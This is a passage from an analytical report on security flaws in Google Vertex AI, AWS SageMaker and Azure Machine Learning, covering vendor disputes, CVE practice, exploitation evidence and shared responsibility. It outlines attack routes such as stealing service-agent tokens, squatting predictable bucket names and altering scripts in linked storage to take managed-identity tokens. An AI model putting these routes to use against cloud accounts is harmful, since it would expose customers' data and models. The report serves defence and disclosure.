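Providers seem more willing to accept a finding when the attacker bypasses a limit the provider had set. Azure's Reader role and the signature on a SageMaker file both set such limits. Custom jobs fit this explanation less well, and the Ray shell contradicts it. Azure's Reader and Google's Vertex AI Viewer are both read-only roles that let their holders change stored files, but Microsoft repaired the Reader flaw, while Google called the Viewer behavior intended.

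Google has treated a similar gap as a vulnerability in other products. In June and July 2026, Google Cloud announced repairs to Cloud Build, which builds software from source code, and Developer Connect, which links Google Cloud to code repositories. These services had checked only the service agent's permissions when retrieving secrets for certain connections, and they now check the user's as well. Google called both privilege escalation vulnerabilities and rated them low and medium severity.

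Vertex AI lacks the same check when a job runs under the default service agent, but adding it would be much more disruptive. Cloud Build needed a new check on one kind of secret, whereas Vertex AI would have to refuse jobs from any user who could not open the data directly, and many existing jobs probably rely on the service agent's access. This disruption could explain why Google left the default alone, but it does not make omitting the check good design.

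Microsoft and AWS may also have changed behaviour they had called intended because they could do so with little disruption to customers. Microsoft could run pipelines from snapshots without breaking customers' jobs, and AWS could narrow the SageMaker role for new users while leaving old roles as they were. Both changes removed much of the danger, so when a provider calls behaviour intended, that does not mean it is safe or will stay the same.

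### The providers' reasons and the researchers' replies

Microsoft gave the fullest explanation, telling Orca Security that it considers storage access equivalent to compute access. Shparaga and Hasson report no explanation from Google beyond "working as intended".

Orca replied that its attack worked under "default, supported setups". In its research on deployed agents, Unit 42 argues more broadly that components can each work as designed and still create a risk in combination, and that documenting a behaviour does not make its security implications obvious.

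The providers may be right about their own designs, but these replies show that a deliberate design can still surprise the administrators who rely on it. For a customer deciding whom to give the Viewer role, whether the design will surprise them matters more than whether it is deliberate, and "working as intended" addresses only the latter.

Most of the researchers work for companies that sell cloud security. All three of Unit 42's articles on Vertex AI list Palo Alto Networks products that offer protection, and Orca's article ends by describing its own platform. Such companies gain attention by calling a behaviour a vulnerability and leading with the worst case. Orca's takeover of a subscription, for instance, worked only if the compute instance belonged to an Owner. The providers have the opposite incentive, because once they accept a flaw they have to repair it and often announce it.

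In the disputed cases, however, the two sides mostly agree on what happened, since a provider that calls a behaviour intended accepts that it occurs. The demonstrations are therefore more reliable than either side's labels. Claims about severity and about how many customers meet the conditions warrant the most caution.

### Why flaws in hosted services had no CVE numbers

For most of the CVE catalogue's history, cloud providers said nothing about flaws they had repaired on their own servers. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) explains that providers thought customers needed no further information to stay secure if they had no update to install.

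Zero Day Initiative's advisories list no CVE for the two clear-text flaws in Azure Machine Learning that Microsoft repaired online in October 2022. The storage key in the compute instance's logs was a similar mistake, but customers had to update the instance, and Microsoft assigned CVE-2023-23382. According to GCVE's *MSRC_CVE-2023-23382* (2023), Microsoft rated the flaw "Important".

Microsoft sometimes announced flaws that had no assigned number. Microsoft (2024) described several request-forgery flaws in Azure Machine Learning, which let an attacker make a server send requests on their behalf. It published the blog post on 17 June 2024, 39 days after the repair.

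Ten days later, Microsoft announced that it would assign CVE numbers to critical flaws in its cloud services whether or not customers had to act. It cited a recent change in the CVE programme's rules. Organisations that assign numbers now "should" do so if a flaw could cause significant harm, or if anyone besides the supplier has to act or assess the risk. The word "should" leaves room for judgement.

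Google made a similar commitment in November 2024, as reported in SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*. Both companies tag these CVE records "exclusively-hosted-service", meaning customers don't need to act. Microsoft also lets customers filter the records out of its update guide, because some don't want to spend time on them.

The commitments to assign CVE numbers cover critical flaws, and practice varies for less severe ones. Google assigned a CVE number to the flaw that misrouted responses, which it rated medium, but its 2026 bulletins about Cloud Build and Developer Connect list no CVE numbers.

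AWS assigned numbers to the flaws in its SageMaker library, which customers had to upgrade. For the SageMaker bucket flaw, neither Aqua Security nor SC Media's *Critical vulnerabilities in 6 AWS services disclosed at Black Hat USA* (2024) gives a number. An AWS spokesperson told SC Media that AWS had fixed the issue and that "no customer action is required". These cases match the older practice of numbering a flaw only when customers have something to install, but they are too few to show AWS's policy across all its services.

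### Microsoft's one-sentence records

A flaw can have a CVE number and still be announced with little detail. Microsoft published CVE-2025-30390 on 30 April 2025 under the title "Azure ML Compute Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability". The full description, reproduced in GCVE (2025), is one sentence stating that improper authorisation in Azure lets an authorised attacker gain privileges over a network.

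Microsoft scored the flaw 9.9 out of 10, while NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, scored it 8.8. The only difference between the assessments is that Microsoft recorded that an attack could affect resources beyond the vulnerable component, and NVD recorded that it could not. The description of the flaw doesn't include enough detail to determine which is right. Customers would most want to know this, because it could determine whether the problem stays inside one service or spreads through an Azure environment.

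The record for CVE-2025-30390 also omits which permission the attacker needed, when the flaw appeared and who found it. Orca and NetSPI both described ways to gain privileges in Azure Machine Learning, but nothing in the record links the flaw to either finding.

Microsoft published at least two more records of this kind in 2025. GCVE lists CVE-2025-49746 as another case of improper authorisation in Azure Machine Learning. Stack.watch's *Azure Machine Learning Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025) describes CVE-2025-49747, published on 18 July, as a missing authorisation check. For other cloud flaws that year, TechBriefly (2025) quotes Microsoft's standard statement that the flaw had "already been fully mitigated" and that users did not need to act.

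The records are an improvement, because before 2024 customers would probably have heard nothing about these flaws. A customer can use them to count the serious flaws in a service and ask Microsoft about them, but not to search its logs for an attack. Google's bulletin on the misrouted responses was far more useful, because it named the faulty header, the affected models and the time of each repair.

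### Two Vertex AI flaws and one bulletin

Google's announcement of CVE-2026-2473, the guessable bucket name in Vertex AI Experiments, appears to contradict itself. In the Google Cloud bulletin of 20 February 2026, Google says that customers do not need to take any action and that it has applied the fix to version 1.133.0 and later. But those are versions of the Python library, which customers install themselves. The GCVE record also says that no action is needed, and it carries the tag for hosted services.

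On the same day, Google published a bulletin about CVE-2026-2472, a flaw in the same library that let an attacker run code in a victim's notebook by altering evaluation results. This time Google told customers to update to version 1.131.0 or later. But it also described this flaw as being in an exclusively hosted service, so it may have applied the label without much care.

Google may also have blocked the Experiments attack on its own servers, which would make its advice correct, but it has not described such a change. If Google fixed only the library, the advice is wrong for anyone using an older version. An administrator who filters out hosted flaws might never see the bulletin.

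The Hacker News found no CVE for the model upload flaw when Hadad published the research in June 2026. Google Cloud's general bulletin list had no entry for it by 7 August, and its Vertex AI bulletin list had none by 30 October, more than six months after the final repair.

This is hard to reconcile with the catalogue's rules. Google had given the flaw its top severity, and customers had to upgrade, so the flaw appears to meet both conditions for a number, although one would be enough. Google also numbered a comparable flaw that customers could do nothing about. vuln.today's *Google Cloud* lists CVE-2026-19485, which involved predictable bucket names in Vertex AI Search for Commerce, a search service for retailers. Google repaired it on its servers by 27 April 2026, and the listing is dated 26 August. That four-month delay suggests a number for the upload flaw could still appear.

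The omission can cause scanning tools to miss the flaw Hadad exploited, because these tools commonly compare installed libraries with lists of known flaws. Version 1.140.0 has the repair for Experiments, so a tool that checks only for CVE-2026-2473 would pass a notebook running it, even though Hadad's attack worked on that version. Upgrading to 1.148.0 or later gives customers both repairs.

### What is known about exploitation

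The published accounts of these flaws contain no confirmed attack, but some data was exposed by accident. A fault sent responses to the wrong recipients, and a mistake by Microsoft's own researchers leaked 38 terabytes.

AWS came closest to announcing a search for affected customers. In 2024 it told Aqua Security that its teams were completing their investigations and that it would directly contact any customers affected by the bucket flaws. Aqua Security does not report the outcome. AWS's later statement to SC Media does not mention any affected customers. AWS may have found none, or it may have told them privately.

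Google sometimes says in its bulletins whether it has seen a flaw exploited. In July and August 2026, it said it had seen no exploitation of two flaws in the software that separates virtual machines. The bulletin about Vertex AI Experiments has no such statement.

CISA rated exploitation as "none" for CVE-2025-30390 and CVE-2026-2473. It recorded the first rating two days after publication and the second three days after, so neither can reflect later discoveries. CISA presumably relies on reports from others, because the provider holds most of the records that would reveal an attack on a hosted service. CISA attaches these ratings to CVE records, so the upload flaw, which has no CVE record, is unrated.

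Automated forecasts are even less suited to hosted services. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. In November 2026, it still put that chance at about 1% for CVE-2025-30390, a hosted-service flaw that Microsoft had announced as repaired 18 months earlier.

The lack of reported attacks offers little reassurance because, for many of these flaws, victims and investigators could not be expected to notice an attack. A thief using a service agent's token would look like the service agent in the storage logs. Theft from a tenant project or a squatted bucket takes place outside the customer's own projects. A company that discovered missing data might blame a stolen password and never learn which flaw the thief had used.

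Researchers also have limited visibility into whether flaws were exploited. Unit 42 said it had seen no exploitation of the upload flaw, but it can observe only its own customers and the incidents it investigates.

There are still some reasons to think attacks were rare. Several of the flaws could be exploited only under narrow conditions, and in most cases the provider fixed the flaw before the researchers explained how to exploit it. Widespread theft would probably have left some trace, such as stolen models for sale or a string of unexplained breaches, though a few careful attacks on chosen companies would be much easier to miss.

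Providers could reduce the uncertainty. Google, for example, could search its records for buckets that match the old staging pattern but belong to a project other than the one in their name. A few test buckets created by researchers would be harmless, but hundreds of matching buckets in one account would suggest an attack. Google has not published the results of such a search.

The Ray shell deserves more concern than the repaired flaws, because XM Cyber has published the method and Google has announced no repair. An attacker who learned of it in January 2026 may still be able to use it. Shparaga and Hasson recommend Google's Agent Engine Threat Detection for monitoring deployed agents but suggest no equivalent for Ray clusters.

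## Dividing responsibility between provider and customer

Google, AWS and Microsoft all make customers responsible for access control. Under Google's responsibility model, for example, a customer's administrator decides who gets the Vertex AI Viewer role, even though the administrator would not expect that role to give someone a root shell. All three providers are much less clear about who is responsible for the accounts, bucket names and scripts that their platforms create automatically.

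### What each provider takes on

AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* separates security "of" the cloud, which is AWS's job, from security "in" the cloud, which is the customer's. The dividing line depends on the service. A customer who rents a virtual machine has to patch its operating system. With S3, AWS runs all the underlying systems, and the customer manages the data and sets the permissions. SageMaker falls between the two, because AWS supplies the notebook machine but the user has root access to it by default and installs the Python library.

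Google Cloud makes a similar division. The provider is always responsible for the network and infrastructure, and the customer is always responsible for its access policies and data. For Vertex AI, Google Cloud says that it secures the platform, "including managing access controls", while customers manage access to their own data and services. A service agent fits both descriptions because Google creates the account and chooses its role, but the role gives access to the customer's data. The guidance doesn't specify who should reduce the role's permissions.

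Google also criticises the shared-responsibility model, saying it "stops short of helping cloud customers achieve better security outcomes". It proposes "shared fate", in which customers keep the same formal duties but the provider takes a more active part in their security. Google does this through ready-made secure configurations, firmer recommendations and a cyber-insurance programme with Munich Re and Allianz.

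According to Microsoft's general guide, customers always keep responsibility for data, accounts, access management and "endpoints", which here seems to mean users' devices. A separate version for AI generally makes whoever performs a task responsible for its security, but lets the provider offer some controls as customer settings. Most of its detail concerns harmful prompts and outputs, so it does little to settle who should protect a script in a storage account. In the AI version, Microsoft also advises organisations to start with finished products such as Copilot, and to build custom models only if they have deep expertise. A company that trains its own model on Azure Machine Learning has therefore chosen the option that leaves the most work to the customer.

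| Provider | Identity and access | Configuration | Data | Platform code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Customer sets permissions with AWS's tools | Each side configures its own layers | Customer | AWS patches what it runs; customer patches its own software |
| Google | Customer controls access to its data and services; Google controls access within the platform | Customer, with Google's recommended settings | Customer | Google updates it; customer adopts new images and containers |
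| Microsoft | Customer | Customer, for the components it controls | Customer | Microsoft secures the AI infrastructure and model hosting |

### Who could see, change and hear about a fault

It is fair to hold customers responsible for a weakness if they could see it, could change it and had heard that it mattered. Applying these conditions to five of the faults that researchers found gives quite different results.

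| Fault | Who could see it | Who could change it | Who heard about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A service agent's default permissions | Google, and customers who knew where to look | Google; customers could often substitute their own account | Readers of Google's documentation and the researchers' reports |
| A bucket name chosen by Google's library | Anyone who read the library's code | Google; customers could name their own bucket | Readers of a bulletin about Experiments; no bulletin about uploads by 30 October 2026 |
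| A script in linked Azure storage | Microsoft, and anyone with access to the storage | Both | Readers of Microsoft's documentation, which was vague before Orca's report |
| A storage key in an Azure log | Anyone who could read the log | Microsoft; customers could rotate the key | Readers of Microsoft's CVE record |
| A serving account's access inside a tenant project | Google, and anyone who got code into the container | Google; customers could substitute their own account | Readers of the researchers' reports |

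Responsibility for the key in the log is the easiest to assign. It was Microsoft's, because Microsoft's software wrote the key there and the workspace's file share accepted no other kind of login, as Surana noted in slides for Black Hat. An administrator could have found the key by reading the log, but had no reason to look. Microsoft is also responsible under its own rule that whoever performs a task is responsible for it. Once Microsoft had published the repair, the customer became responsible for updating the instance and replacing the key, because only the customer could do so.

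Google is almost as clearly responsible for the tenant project. Customers could choose another account for a deployed model, but they could not see what the default account could read, so they could not judge whether replacing it was worth the effort.

Microsoft and the customer were both responsible for the script in linked storage. The customer owned the storage account and decided who could write to it, while Microsoft decided that scheduled jobs would read their code from there. Until Microsoft clarified its documentation, though, customers had little warning of what write access to the account allowed.

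Customers could choose the name of the staging bucket, but they had no reason to, since uploads to Vertex AI worked even if they didn't specify one.

Service agents are the hardest case because customers can see them only if they know where to look. Google creates service agents outside the customer's project, so they do not appear in the project's list of service accounts. According to Google Cloud, they also do not appear on the console's main permissions page until the administrator ticks the box "Include Google-provided role grants". Google Cloud's *Service agents* explains that Google creates an agent at some point after the customer starts using a service, so an administrator who reviews a new project before its first training job may find none.

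Notes published as *BSides Las Vegas 2026* (2026) describe a tool, shown at that security conference, that listed 200 service agents across 153 Google Cloud services, with 4,353 permissions. One project would use only some of these agents, but few administrators could review even that smaller set from memory.

Some customers heard about the service agents from public bodies. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency response team, published *Privilege Escalation Vulnerability Discovered in Google Vertex AI* (2026) four days after Shparaga and Hasson's report. It rated the problem as high severity and blamed "insecure default configurations". An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions* (2026), similarly blames the defaults for Unit 42's attack on Agent Engine. An AI system wrote the entry's summary, and the OECD says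 the monitor does not represent its official views. Such warnings are useful but do not replace official guidance on which duties belong to the provider of an AI service and which to its customer.

### Who answers for a default

A default is difficult to assign because the provider chooses it and the customer may change it.

Providers have a practical reason to set broad default permissions. A new customer's first training job has to read data from somewhere, and Google cannot know in advance which bucket. Many service agents are also necessary for their services to work. Google Cloud warns that some services may fail if customers create agents early and don't grant them their usual roles. For the same reason, it recommends exempting service agents from broad rules that deny access.

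A student with one public dataset and a hospital with patient records need different restrictions, and either might object to the other's. A strict default can also weaken security. In EMR Studio, for example, a blocked setup could lead users to choose a role with wider access.

The critics reply that customers cannot limit an identity they do not know exists. Shparaga and Hasson call service agents "invisible" for this reason. That is a slight exaggeration because the tick box reveals them, but it helps only people who already suspect there is something to find. Google's own case for shared fate supports the critics. Google Cloud says that most cloud breaches result from misconfiguration, that customers struggle to keep up with products that keep changing, and that they need "best practices by default".

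The critics have the better argument. Differences between customers are a good reason to offer a setting, but not to make broad access the default. If the default is too narrow, a job fails with an error and somebody adds the missing permission, which causes some annoyance and support calls. Excess access can remain for years because jobs run normally and nobody has a reason to check.

Google has also narrowed some defaults, so the services affected evidently did not need the powerful Editor role to work from the start. It used to give this role automatically to certain default accounts, including the Compute Engine account that Tenable found behind many Workbench notebooks. For organisations created after 3 May 2024, a policy that is on by default prevents this. Google made a similar change in April 2026 to the Google APIs Service Agent, which now normally gets a much narrower role in new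 projects.

In both cases, as with SageMaker's default role, the change applied only to new customers. Existing customers, who probably have the most data in their projects, have to find and fix a setting that the provider no longer considers suitable for new ones.

A provider should be responsible for a default at least until it has told customers plainly what the default allows. Google has done this for custom jobs, at least for administrators who read the warning in the role list, so a customer who now gives the custom-job permission to a large group shares the blame for the consequences. Google remains responsible for the Ray shell because the Viewer role carries no such warning.

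### The 2023 dispute over Azure Functions

Microsoft and Orca Security had much the same argument about Azure Functions in April 2023, two years before Orca published its research on Azure Machine Learning. Azure Functions runs small pieces of code in response to events.

Orca Security started with an account that had the Storage Account Contributor role. This role includes permission to list storage account keys, which its name doesn't suggest, and a key gives full control of an account's contents. One of the storage accounts held a function's code. Orca changed that code to obtain the access token of the function's managed identity. In the demonstration, that identity had permission to run commands on virtual machines.

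Microsoft's *Best practices regarding Azure Storage Keys, Azure Functions* concluded that this "was not a security issue". Customers manage access under the shared-responsibility model, and these customers had granted too much access. Microsoft noted that by default only a storage account's creator and any owners who inherit rights over it can list its keys. It recommended built-in roles that let people read files without seeing the keys.

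Orca had tried one of those roles and got an error when opening file shares in Azure's web portal, which still required permission to list keys. Microsoft confirmed the limitation and said it would update the portal. Until then, an administrator who followed the advice would have seen it fail and might well have gone back to the broader role.

Orca also objected to Microsoft leaving access by storage key on by default for every new storage account while recommending that customers turn it off. A provider that advises against its own default can hardly argue that the default suits most customers. But Orca acknowledged that many existing systems depend on the keys and that long-standing customers might not be able to turn them off quickly.

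Microsoft and Orca also differed on where a function's code is stored. Microsoft said that most setups did not, by default, keep it in the storage account used for general operations. Microsoft's current guide for Functions is closer to Orca's description. On the Consumption and Premium hosting plans, the code is in a file share in the linked storage account, which Microsoft says is usually the one used for general operations.

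Microsoft promised two larger changes. Functions would connect to storage with an identity by default once that feature was ready, and Microsoft planned support for new storage accounts to have key access turned off by default. Progress has been partial:

- Function apps still connect by default with a connection string, which contains a key. An identity is optional, and the file shares that hold code on some plans still cannot use one.
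- A newer hosting plan, Flex Consumption, can use managed identities throughout, and Microsoft's *Quickstart* for that plan sets one up.
- Customers have been able to turn off key access to a storage account since May 2021, according to Microsoft (2021). But a new account has no value for this setting, and Microsoft explains that Azure treats a missing value as permission to use keys.

By September 2025, Microsoft (2025) was telling developers to use identity-based login by default, which left the work of switching to them. Microsoft's *Disable Shared Key authorization and enforce with Azure Policy* tells customers to study how their programs use storage and move every program to another login method before disabling the shared keys. A company with ten years of scripts could spend months on this.

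Azure Machine Learning customers have had even less choice, because compute instances still required key access as of February 2026. Microsoft first responded to Orca Security's later pipeline research as it had in 2023, but this time it also changed the product, which made scheduled jobs safer without customers having to change permissions.

### Where the customer's control runs out

Vertex AI customers can use their own encryption keys, choose where Google stores their data, set a security perimeter around services and turn on Access Transparency, which logs what Google's staff do with customer content. Google Cloud notes that some generative AI features do not support all of these controls. None of the controls would show a customer what the prediction account can read in a tenant project, and Unit 42's researchers could not get a full list even from inside the serving container.

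AWS suggests that customers rely on its compliance documents for the parts of a service they cannot inspect. These documents can show that a provider reviews its permissions regularly, but they are unlikely to include the kind of detail that mattered in these cases, such as that one serving account can open a neighbouring model's files.

Google monitors the platform and expects customers to monitor their own applications, but Google Cloud acknowledges that responsibilities for handling incidents "aren't easily defined". If someone copied a model from a tenant project, the customer would know how much the model was worth and Google would have the logs, so neither could investigate properly without the other.

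Client libraries cause a different problem, because the provider writes them but the customer decides when to install them. Responsibility can also depend on where software runs. For example, a Google Cloud bulletin from October 2023 described flaws in TorchServe, a model-serving program included in some of Google's ready-made containers. Customers who had deployed those containers on Vertex AI did not need to do anything, because the platform did not expose the vulnerable interface. Customers who ran the same containers elsewhere had to restrict the interface and upgrade.

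Customers have to install fixes to Google's Python library themselves, so they need to hear about them promptly. Google released the fix for CVE-2026-2472, the flaw that let altered evaluation results run code in a notebook, on 16 December 2025 and published the bulletin 66 days later. Attackers also read bulletins, so a delay can protect customers who upgrade routinely, but it doesn't help a research team that has kept the same library version for a year to keep its experiments repeatable.

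Responsibility for a library flaw therefore changes over time. The provider is responsible until a fix exists. Once the provider has released and announced the fix, a customer who doesn't upgrade is responsible for that choice. Between the release and the announcement, a customer may be vulnerable and able to fix the problem but unaware of it, and only the provider can shorten that period.

### One fine-tuned model on each platform

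A regional newspaper has fine-tuned a small open language model on its archive and decades of readers' letters so reporters can ask it about local history. Before choosing a cloud provider, the paper's four-person data team runs a copy of the model on each platform. The table lists what the team can control and what it has to leave to the provider.

| Platform | Controls the team can set | Risks that remain with the provider |
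|---|---|---|
| Vertex AI | Its own service account for each job and deployment; a named staging bucket; library version 1.148.0 or later; a separate project for untested models; a dedicated endpoint; who may create jobs, deploy models and view clusters | What Google's accounts can read in the tenant project; the service agents' default roles; faults in the proxies that carry requests |
| SageMaker | An execution role limited to the model's own files; which roles each person may pass; who may change notebook startup scripts; network isolation; a policy condition on bucket owners; current library versions | Separation between customers' notebooks; the bucket names that AWS's services choose; the contents of ready-made policies |
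| Azure Machine Learning | Who can write to the workspace's storage or read its key; single sign-on; a managed identity with few permissions; datastores without saved credentials; current software on compute instances | What Microsoft's background programs write to logs; where jobs get their code; which features still require a storage key |

The team should first restrict each identity's permissions, because this limits the damage any hostile code can do, however it gets in. On Vertex AI, this means replacing the default accounts. On SageMaker, it means writing an execution role that can read the model and little else, instead of accepting AmazonSageMakerFullAccess. On Azure, the team has to restrict the managed identity and also turn off single sign-on.

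These settings take perhaps a few days to configure, but other controls need continuing attention. Someone on the team has to keep track of library versions on all three platforms, update Azure's compute instances and check that nobody has turned single sign-on back on. Google Cloud's feed of Vertex AI bulletins is worth following, although the team would not have learned about the flaw in model uploads from it. With four people to do this work, the newspaper may decide to use a single platform that they can look after properly.

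The team cannot change anything in the right-hand column, but it can ask the providers about it before signing a contract. It could ask Google which files the default prediction account can read, and Microsoft whether new compute instances still have single sign-on turned on. It can check Microsoft's answer by creating an instance, but to check Google's, the team would have to try to break into its own serving container.

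The newspaper also chooses the training data. The readers' letters include names, home addresses and some very personal stories, traces of which could remain in the tuned weights. If the team removes those details before training, a thief who copies the model will get much less, even if the theft exploits a fault in a part of the platform that the newspaper cannot see.
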